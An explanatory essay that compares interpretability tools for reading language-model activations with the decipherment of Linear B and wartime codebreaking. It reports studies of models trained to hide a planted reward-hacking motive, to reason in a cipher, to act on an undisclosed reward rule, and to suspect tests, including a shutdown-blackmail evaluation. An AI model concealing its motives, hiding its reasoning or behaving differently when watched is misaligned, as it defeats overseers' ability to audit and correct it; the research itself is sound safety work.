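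Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracles could reveal hidden tendencies in six models they had trained on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between the activations of the altered model and the original on the same harmless prompt. Another model then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the training had changed. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as an existing method that needed about 100 trial runs to tune. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the altered model. Because most of the altered models behaved well on other subjects, it's unclear whether a higher score was possible.

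Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA, since the original wasn't public. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the answers right, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Low scores could be partly due to the target models' unreliable recall of these facts. The targets answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or no.

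Text inversion can't account for successes like these. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with NLAs by running identical text through three secret-word versions of the same model. The verbalizer gave three different answers, but the answers should have been the same if it had only been reconstructing the text.

A reading can contain the correct word by coincidence if the verbalizer produces that word for every model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each secret word appeared in readings of the wrong models. Most of the words rarely did, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the readings of models with a different secret word. "Song" was also a frequent false alarm, and both words had seemed to be among the method's best results. A researcher therefore needs to compare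 each word's hit rate with its false-alarm rate, because an average over all the words would have hidden this problem.

Even a genuine hit shows only that the word was present in the activations, not that the target wrote its hints using the pattern the oracle read.

### Outside the original tests

The released oracles were less useful on problems that their developers hadn't chosen. About half of their free-text answers about a model's reasoning were too vague to check, and others were specific but wrong. In one experiment, the target model received a maths problem that was either complete or missing necessary information. Later in its working, it wrote the same neutral phrase for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The testers gave the oracle only the activations from this phrase and asked about missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete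 problems in 53 of 54 cases.

They also tried to recover facts that Chinese models have learned but withhold, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the model it was reading, so it contained the same facts. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened its censorship.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems. They wrote new training questions by splitting a model's chain of thought in two and asking about the second part. The oracle saw activations only from the first part, and the questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of that part alone. This change helped the most, and together with several smaller changes it raised the average score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.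 The oracles became noticeably less vague, but they still often made things up.

Bauer and colleagues also argued that one earlier failure was partly a measurement error. The testers had found that oracles were nearly useless for detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle was right exactly half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it assigned a higher probability to "Yes" when "Yes" was correct, which gave it an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The correction is fair, but the earlier testers had also measured AUROC on their own examples, and it was only 0.60 when the oracle received the model's whole response.

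### Knowing when an oracle is right

An oracle that is right 21% of the time could still be useful if people could tell which of its answers to believe. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, used the secret-word test to look for a way to do this. They combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three ways of asking the oracle the question, which gave 6,000 cases for each of four oracles. Without activations, the oracle's input would be identical for every secret word, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

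They compared five ways to attach a confidence score to an answer. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures here.

| Where the confidence score comes from | AUROC on the four oracles |
|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 0.40–0.53 |
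| The probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability the oracle gave to its answer | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers to the same question | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle's scores for the 20 possible words | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score the oracle wrote was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers worked much better. Bauer and colleagues had found the same on their own version of the test, where the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this meant discarding about four-fifths of the cases.

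The best method by far was to supply the list of 20 possible words and have the oracle score each one. This also made its answers more accurate. Depending on the oracle, 53% to 65% were right, compared with 22% to 43% when it answered freely. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words and instead gave something like "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. In a third to a half of those cases, the right word still scored highest when the oracle had to choose from the list, so the oracle often gets more information from the activations than its written answer shows.

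Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. Given a list, the oracle will also choose one of the 20 words even if the model has no secret, so an auditor would need to run the same procedure on ordinary models and measure the oracle's confidence on them.

Agreement is also an imperfect check, because an oracle can be consistently wrong. In the secret-word test, the oracle has no information about the secret beforehand, so it is unlikely to give the same wrong word every time. The verbalizer in the PersonaQA tests was strongly biased toward the same stereotyped answer, so asking it 20 times would probably have produced high agreement on wrong answers.

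### A planted motive

Anthropic's researchers gave NLAs the harder task of helping to find a model's hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Its creators had first trained it on made-up documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

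Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the target. They chose it because it didn't know about the earlier published research on this target. It could talk to the target, and its other tools varied between runs. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew about the biases and was exploiting them, not just list odd habits. According to Anthropic, the investigator succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time when it had an NLA and no access to the target's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

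In a typical successful case, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases, some of which named the Oxford study. SAEs revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but nothing that connected the habits to reward models.

The grading rules may have raised the scores a little. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier version of the rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. They added a clause to correct this and adjusted the rules until the grades matched their own on 22 reports. The change was reasonable because the exercise was meant to test whether internals could reveal the motive, and the same rules applied to SAEs.

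A more serious problem is that the verbalizer had also learned the planted fact. The NLA's own training text didn't mention the Oxford study, but its two models started as copies of the target, which had already been trained on the made-up documents. This closely resembles the case in the last row of the PersonaQA table. The verbalizer could mention the study whenever an activation relates to chocolate, whether or not the target was representing the study then.

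There is some evidence against this explanation. NLAs trained on a later layer of the same target often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer's own knowledge were enough to produce mentions of reward models, those NLAs should have produced them too. A direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations recorded while the original Haiku 3.5, which never saw the documents, writes about chocolate. Any mention of the Oxford study would then have to come from the verbalizer.

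The distinction may not matter much to an auditor. The target had learned about the study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard the result as drawing out knowledge it already had. An auditor who gets that knowledge from a retrained copy of the target has still found the cause of the target's behaviour. But the result is much weaker evidence that an NLA's description of any particular activation is correct. When the investigator could search only the part of the training data that contained the made-up documents, it also did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

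### Reasoning in a known cipher

So far the known answers have been single facts or motives. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, created a case where the answer is an entire train of thought. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". Anyone can reverse the cipher, so the researchers knew what the model had written. They then tried to recover it from the model's activations as if they didn't know the code.

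The model answered 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For a question about the first American woman in space, for example, it had to identify Sally Ride, connect her to California and name Sacramento. It was right 72% of the time. Fang and Marks applied the logit lens, which turns a middle-layer activation into a likely next token, at each step of the text the model wrote in cipher. In the later middle layers, the top token was often the English version of the word the model was about to encipher. The match was best around layer 58.

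The raw output was a jumble of fragments, so the researchers kept only the high-scoring tokens and used a smaller model to turn them into readable English. A third model rated the result's match to the true text well above that of two unrelated transcripts.

The smaller model may have contributed some of the content. If the fragments include "president", "Roosevelt", "born" and "capital", a language model can fill in New York and Albany from its own knowledge. Giving it only the original question would have shown how much it could write without the fragments. The logit lens result doesn't have this problem, because the English words came directly from the target's activations and the researchers compared them with the deciphered text word by word.

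The experiment's implications are less clear for codes that a model develops on its own. Fang and Marks made their training data by enciphering the model's own English reasoning. The easiest way for the model to learn this may have been to keep thinking in English and translate at the end. They point out that a code arising from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English at all. If it didn't, the logit lens would not reveal recognizable text.

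### From planted facts to natural states

A planted fact may be easier to read than a natural one, because narrow fine-tuning can leave an obvious trace in a model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. To reduce this problem, 90% of the training data for the secret-word models was ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues still describe their tests as simplified, because real training changes a model in many ways at once. Anthropic calls its planted motive a toy model of misalignment.

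Planted facts could also be harder to read than natural ones. The target model in PersonaQA learned about each person from a few hundred artificial texts, and its knowledge broke down when the questions changed form. A model trained on millions of documents about a subject may represent it much more robustly. So known-answer tests don't give even a reliable upper or lower limit on how well a decoder would read natural states.

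Known answers also helped researchers choose which layer to read. On one model, Torrielli and colleagues got 6% accuracy with activations from halfway through the layers and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. They picked the better depth because they could check the answers. Fang and Marks call their method unsupervised, but they chose layer 58 by comparing its output with the deciphered text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA at a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Someone looking for a motive that nobody planted would have to guess the layer or try them all, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false alarm.

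Li and colleagues suggest two tests that are closer to natural conditions. One uses a target model whose training data covers events too recent to be in the verbalizer's, so researchers don't have to plant knowledge that only the target has. In the other, researchers collect questions that the two models answer differently and check whether the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations. An older version of the target might serve as the verbalizer in both tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a Claude model, although they didn't study this carefully.

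These tests would still be about facts, which someone can look up. If a model learned to conceal its intentions during ordinary training, nobody would have a record of what it intended. The 12–15% success rate is for finding a planted motive, and the chance of finding an intention that wasn't planted could be higher or lower.

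## Predicting what has not yet been seen

People can check a reading without a record of the right answer by working out what it predicts and testing that. Michael Ventris had no bilingual text to help him decipher Linear B. In June 1952 he suggested that the tablets were in Greek, and the following spring an archaeologist tried the sounds he had assigned to the signs on a tablet that Ventris had never seen.

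### A grid without sounds

Arthur Evans began finding Linear B tablets at Knossos, on Crete, in 1900, and Carl Blegen found more at Pylos, on the Greek mainland, from 1939. The tablets are palace accounts. A typical entry has a few words, a picture of the thing counted, and a number. Nearly ninety signs spell the words, which suggests that each sign stands for a syllable. Scholars could also infer some meanings from the layout before they could read the script. For example, a word that stood before the sum at the foot of a list had to mean something like "total".

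Alice Kober, an American classicist, found a way to relate signs without knowing their sounds. The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* explains it with the Italian for "good", *buono* or *buona*. Written with one sign per syllable, these would be *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*, so the last signs differ but share the consonant *n*. Anyone who recognises the two forms as one word with different endings can put those signs in the same row of a table without knowing the consonant.

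Ventris did the same for vowels. If *nuovo* and *nuova* ("new") change in the same way, then *no* and *vo* share one vowel, and *na* and *va* share another. Pictures of men and women beside the words showed which forms were masculine and which feminine. He found more links where scribes spelled a word in two ways or corrected one sign to another.

As his collaborator Chadwick recounts in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958), Ventris had a grid by September 1951 with five columns for vowels and fifteen rows for consonants. It had some errors and no confirmed sounds. This is part of the version from early 1952, with the numbers that scholars use for the signs:

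| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant 6 | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Consonant 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant 9 | 73 | 15 | 80 |

A decipherer with a complete and correct grid would only have to identify five vowels and fifteen consonants. There are 5! × 15! ways to do that, or about 47 bits of choice, compared with about 440 bits without a grid, so the unicity distance is much shorter.

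### From place names to Greek

Ventris expected the language to be related to Etruscan, but on 1 June 1952 he sent other scholars a note, which he called "a frivolous digression", asking whether it might be Greek. He started with a group of words that appeared in many kinds of list and guessed that they were place names.

He also guessed three sounds. Sign 08 was common at the start of words and rare inside them, as a plain vowel would be in a syllabary, so he took it to be *a*. Signs 06 and 37 looked like *na* and *ti* in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script that scholars could already read. This suggested consonant 8 was *n* and vowel 1 was *i*, so sign 30, which combined them, would be *ni*.

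Homer mentions Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos. A syllabary would have to spell it roughly as *a-mi-ni-so*, and Ventris looked for a word with sign 08 first and sign 30 third. He found only one suitable word, 08-73-30-12. The grid could have ruled out this reading, but 73 was already in the column for *i*, as *mi* required. If 12 was *so*, then consonant 7 was *s* and vowel 2 was *o*.

Other values now followed without more guessing. Sign 52 had to be *no*, so another supposed place name, 70-52-12, ended in *-no-so*. Sign 70 was in the column for *o*, and if its consonant was *k*, the word was *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. Scholars had already worked out from the arithmetic that 05-12 and 05-31 meant "total". These words now became *to-so* and *to-sa*, which are close to the Greek for "so much".

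However, the Greek was oddly spelled. Ventris had to suppose that scribes left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* at the end of a syllable, and that they used one set of signs for both *l* and *r* and another for *k*, *g* and *kh*. *Poimen* ("shepherd") became *po-me*, and *khalkos* ("bronze") became *ka-ko*. Emmett Bennett, who had drawn up the list of signs, told Ventris he disliked this freedom to supply letters. Ventris announced his solution on BBC radio on 1 July, but later that month he admitted he doubted it every other day.

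### The tripod tablet

Blegen's team dug up tablet Ta 641 at Pylos in June 1952, but nobody could read it until the team finished cleaning it the following spring. By then Ventris and Chadwick had written an article that gave values for 65 signs. On 16 May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the values on this tablet, and asked whether coincidence was excluded.

These are the entries that impressed him, without the words for "larger" and "smaller" that describe some of the vessels:

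| Words on the tablet | Meaning in Greek | Picture | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | three-legged cauldron | 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | three-legged cauldron | 1 |
| *di-pa … qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared vessel | vessel with four handles | 1 |
| *di-pa-e … ti-ri-o-we-e* | two three-eared vessels | vessel with three handles | 2 |
| *di-pa … ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared vessel | vessel with three handles | 1 |
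| *di-pa … a-no-we* | earless vessel | vessel with no handles | 1 |

Greek speakers called the handles of a pot its ears. Early Greek also had a special ending for two of something, which appears here in the entries with a 2. *Qe-to-ro* resembles the Latin *quattuor* ("four") rather than the classical Greek *tetra-*, but linguists had long predicted that early Greek had a sound like *qu*.

Parts of the tablet fit the decipherment less well. One kind of jar is called *qe-to*, which matched no obvious Greek word. *Di-pa* should be Homer's *depas*, but its first vowel is wrong, and translators usually render *depas* as "cup". The word for "larger" has the ending used for two things, but its entry lists only one vessel. Chadwick attributes this to a mistake by the scribe, who was about to write an entry with two. That is plausible, but supporters of a wrong decipherment would also need explanations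 like this.

### Beattie's objections

Arthur Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh, published the main attack on the decipherment in 1956. He admitted that the tablet Ta 641 had probably done more than anything else to convince scholars. But he thought its words matched the pictures by chance, because Ventris's rules allowed so many pronunciations for each sign. By one count, *ka* could stand for 70 different syllables, so a word of three such signs would have 343,000 possible readings. Beattie also complained that nobody could tell whether Ventris had used the most convincing words to set the signs' values.

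Chadwick replied in 1957, and at greater length in his book. Many of the supposed combinations exclude one another, and a reading also has to be a word that the scribes could have used. He answered the charge of circularity with the example of a codebreaker who reads XYZ in an English message as GOD. Then ZYX has to be DOG, XYYZ GOOD and YZZ ODD. It doesn't matter which word the codebreaker started with, because a wrong start would turn the others into nonsense.

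In 1958 Beattie alleged that Ventris had seen tablet Ta 641, or a photograph of it, before he settled on sound values for the signs. Blegen answered that the tablet had been locked away until late July 1952, after Ventris had proposed that the language was Greek, and had remained illegible until 1953. In 1959 Beattie claimed instead that Ventris had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. Nobody could disprove this by producing the tablet, because by Beattie's account it no longer existed.

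Later finds are a better answer to the charge. In the spring of 1955, Chadwick found the missing left end of a tablet with two rows of horses' heads while sorting neglected fragments in the museum at Iraklion, on Crete. The new piece had the words that introduced the rows, *i-qo* and *o-no*, Greek for "horses" and "asses". The match isn't perfect, because the scribe drew the asses just like the horses. Scholars had also proposed the value *dwo* for a rare sign, and on a tablet found later at Pylos, that sign spells the word for "two" and is followed by the figure 2.

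### The odds of a coincidence

Chadwick calls the odds against a chance match on Ta 641 astronomical, but doesn't give a figure. A rough estimate should count only matches that depend on the signs' sounds, because only those test the decipherment. The same word appears beside both of the four-handled vessels, but that would be true whatever the signs sounded like, so it doesn't count. If the sound values are wrong, four pieces of text have to match by luck: *ti-ri* ("three"), *qe-to-ro* ("four"), *po-de* ("feet") and *o-we* ("eared"). Their nine signs are all different, so no value counts twice.

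Suppose each sign had been given one of 60 values arbitrarily. A two-sign piece could then be read in 3,600 ways and a three-sign piece in 216,000. Suppose also that a lenient reader would accept one reading in 100 as Greek for what the picture shows. The chance that all four pieces match is then (1/100)⁴, or one in 100 million. Blegen had other new tablets to choose from and wrote about the most striking one. If he picked the best of 500 similar tablets, the chance rises to about one in 200,000.

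The result depends heavily on how lenient the reader is. If the reader would accept one result in ten, the chance of a match somewhere in 500 tablets is about one in 20, and Beattie would have had a point. But the reader would then have to accept 21,600 ways to write "four". Even accepting one in 100 would mean allowing 2,160 ways, so that rate is already generous to Beattie.

Ventris might have adjusted the sound values he gave the signs until the old tablets read as Greek. New tablets might then tend to look Greek too, but their words would still have to match the pictures. A match like this supports only the values of the signs involved. One of the 65 values in the article turned out to be completely wrong.

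### When a prediction is evidence

Ta 641 is strong evidence because Ventris had fixed his sign values before anyone could read the tablet, and wrong values would probably have produced nonsense beside the pictures. Newbold's messages meet neither condition.

A prediction can meet both conditions and still be poor evidence. Kircher correctly restored the missing signs on his obelisk, but he could copy them from another side. Nobody could have copied the sounds *ti-ri-po-de* from Ta 641, because the tablet shows a tripod but not how to pronounce the signs beside it.

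For a language model, the input text is the equivalent of the obelisk's other side. Suppose a verbalizer's description implies that the model is about to answer in French. If the user wrote in French, the prediction will probably come true, but anyone could have made it without the activation. A correct prediction is much better evidence if the user wrote in English and nothing in the message suggests French.

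### Labels as predictions

An early test of this kind looked at neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on ten texts, five on which it fired most strongly and five chosen at random.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each neuron's label as a stricter prediction that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and nothing else. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each neuron, they wrote new sentences with words the label covered, and searched a large collection of text for words that made the neuron fire.

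On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that GPT-4's labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired (recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Labels assigned to random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons. But among these neurons, the labels that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

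Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five texts with the strongest firing all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The mistake shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 1% of all texts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The label would usually get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

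Huang and colleagues also tried predicting from groups of neurons, with a probe trained to combine them. With 16 neurons that had similar labels, the F1 score rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Training a probe to combine neurons had removed most of the advantage of having the right label. In a separate test, they changed the neurons' values and found little or no sign that the model used them as the labels implied.

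Many researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features, but they still test labels by checking predictions made from them. Heap and colleagues used a test like this when they found that label scores were similar for trained and random networks.

### Finding the steps of latent reasoning

A label is fairly easy to test because it covers many future cases, whereas a supposed chain of latent reasoning concerns a single problem. The model may not have needed the chain at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether it did in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* They studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, which feed an activation back into the model in place of a written token. They trained small versions of both, based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, to take six latent steps before answering.

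Researchers tested whether models needed their latent reasoning steps by stopping them after zero to five of the six steps and making them answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98% of their steps. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by using its latent steps to search many paths at once. The result doesn't rule out such a search, but Coconut's high scores can't depend on the latent steps.

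The models did need latent steps for arithmetic word problems, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the calculations in those steps. They applied the logit lens to each step and kept the top ten tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected calculations are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top tokens included 3 and 10 at an early step and 30 at the next. A later step had 5 and 8, followed by 40, and 70 appeared at the end.

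The working counted as found if all its numbers appeared in a suitable order. Depending on the model, at least one valid version appeared in 65 to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly, and in 24 to 36% of those it got wrong. The null control was a search for the working of five other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of the five appeared only 2 to 8% of the time.

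The high figures depend on a rule that counted numbers in the question as found even if they didn't appear in the latent steps. Without it, the rate for three of the four models falls from 65–71% to 8–17%. These models seem to store their intermediate results but not the numbers that go into them. The null control used the same rule but benefited less, because its working came from another problem and mostly involved different numbers. A harder control would use wrong working made from the question's own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15.

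Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method does more to rule out such alternatives, and it doesn't require knowing the correct working beforehand. It takes the top whole number at a latent step and lists the calculations that could have produced it. In Carmen's problem, 30 could be 10 × 3, but it could also be 3 × 8 + 6 if a 6 were available, or a number that the model associates with puzzles. Each explanation implies a different result if the question changes. If the step is 10 × 3, changing the number of crosswords from 3 to 4 should change the 30 to 40.

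They tried three changes for each candidate step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they confirmed a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when they required at least one successful change per step, 84% when they required two, and 67% when they required all three. The last figure is the most convincing because the method tries candidates until one passes, and a wrong candidate could pass a single check by luck. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers and up to 49 points lower for the Coconut model based on Llama.

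These checks tie a number in the latent steps to a particular calculation, but they don't show that later steps use that number. Both designs also learned from written-out solutions, so their hidden steps unsurprisingly resemble human ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the method may not work on a model that learned latent reasoning without such solutions.

### Does a model suspect a test?

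A model might behave better when it suspects that researchers are testing it. If it never writes down that suspicion, nobody can check a reading of the suspicion against the model's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made changes that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, and checked whether NLA descriptions mentioned testing correspondingly more or less often.

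The researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, and another model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. One description that did was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97% of them.

In the first experiment, the researchers compared 16 evaluations with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never expressed suspicion in writing. But with only 50 transcripts, the true floor could be from below 1% to about 14%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of a difference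 from real use.

The second experiment used the difference between Opus's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it reduced the share. If the three results for each evaluation (added, unchanged and subtracted) had come in random order, all six would match the predicted order about once in 47,000 tries.

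In the third experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11. This is weaker evidence, because several of the changes were small enough that they could be noise, and some of the shares were already low.

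Taken together, these results are unlikely to be luck. It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer itself is recognising the tests. A multiple-choice chemistry question looks like a test to almost anyone, so an activation that represents only the question's format might lead the verbalizer to mention a benchmark. The first and third experiments don't exclude this, because they compare different texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer with only one activation has little opportunity to draw such conclusions.

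The second experiment is better in this respect because the prompts stay the same. Adding the difference shows only that the NLA can detect something the researchers put there. Subtracting it is more informative. This removed mentions of testing that the NLA had produced from the unaltered activations, so those activations probably contained something related to testing. But it might have represented "this looks like a test question" rather than "someone is testing me".

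The NLA also missed suspicion that Opus had put in writing. In one evaluation, Opus learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. Opus wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA flagged such suspicion. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where Opus wrote it.

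Anthropic's researchers warn that the measure is relative and not calibrated, so flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript is also arbitrary, and it magnifies small differences. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, independently of the others, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. If one in 100 were, it would flag about 40%.

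### A fault in the training data

An NLA also helped the same team predict the model's behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

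They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

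The researchers could not have learned this just by reading the conversations, though someone might have guessed it from the behaviour alone. The early mentions of the right language are harder to explain without the activations, since little in the English text suggested Arabic or Korean. But the team already knew which language each reply was in when they counted the mentions. A stricter test would be to run the NLA on new English messages before the model replies, and to predict which replies will be in another language, and which one.

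## Changing the internal state and watching the behaviour

Scholars can check a reading of Linear B only against other texts. The people who used the script are dead, so nobody can alter a tablet and see what a palace storekeeper does next. Codebreakers with a living enemy can also test a reading by changing something and watching how the enemy responds, as American codebreakers did in May 1942.

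Joseph Rochefort's naval intelligence unit at Pearl Harbor could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. It had learned of a planned attack on a place the Japanese called AF. Rochefort thought AF was Midway, an atoll with an American base, but some officers in Washington doubted it. The navy used an undersea cable, which the Japanese couldn't overhear, to tell Midway to announce in an uncoded radio message that its desalination plant had broken down. A Japanese listening station picked up the announcement, and the Americans soon decoded a Japanese report that AF was short of water.

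The story was false, and a water shortage was unlikely to come up otherwise, so the Japanese had little reason to connect one with AF unless AF was Midway. If Midway had announced good weather instead, a report of good weather at AF could easily have been a coincidence.

Rochefort's unit changed what the Japanese were writing about. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing the prompt and seeing whether the reading changes. But they can also change an activation while the model is running. This is as if the Americans had replaced AF with another code name in the Japanese orders and watched where the fleet went. It can show that the model uses the information as well as containing it.

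### Patching and steering

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an activation from one part of the model. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the activation in that part with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where the landmark is.

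A whole activation contains many things, so this doesn't show which of them changed the answer. A narrower patch copies only the amount along one direction, *v*, which has length 1. If *p*_A is the amount in the Eiffel Tower activation and *p*_B the amount in the Colosseum activation *h*_B, the patch is

*h*_B → *h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*.

Steering adds a direction without copying a value from another run. The direction, Δ, is often the difference between two activations, as in the experiments on whether Opus suspected a test. One version of the formula is

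*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h* and α sets the strength. Suppose *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and Δ is (−6, 8), which has length 10. Dividing Δ by its length gives (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5, the researcher adds 0.5 × 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.5, 2), and the activation becomes (1.5, 6). A Δ of (−0.006, 0.008) would give exactly the same result, because the formula keeps only its direction.

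### Editing a description

A researcher can use an NLA to make the change in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme.

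To test this, they rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the rewritten description into activations, and they added the difference at a single token, the line break, to steer the model. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

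The team also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The team may therefore have edited the wrong layer in Opus, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

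A bigger problem is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made Opus more likely to write "mouse" even if Opus had no plan for the steering to change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a rule that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, so the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of one token in the rule and averaged the resulting directions. Adding this average at that token made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did, and Opus still always answered with a number.

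This is better evidence because neither "reward" nor "penalty" is an answer to the question. To answer with an odd number after the edit, Opus would have to combine the penalty with the fact that it applies to even numbers. The random direction also helps rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect.

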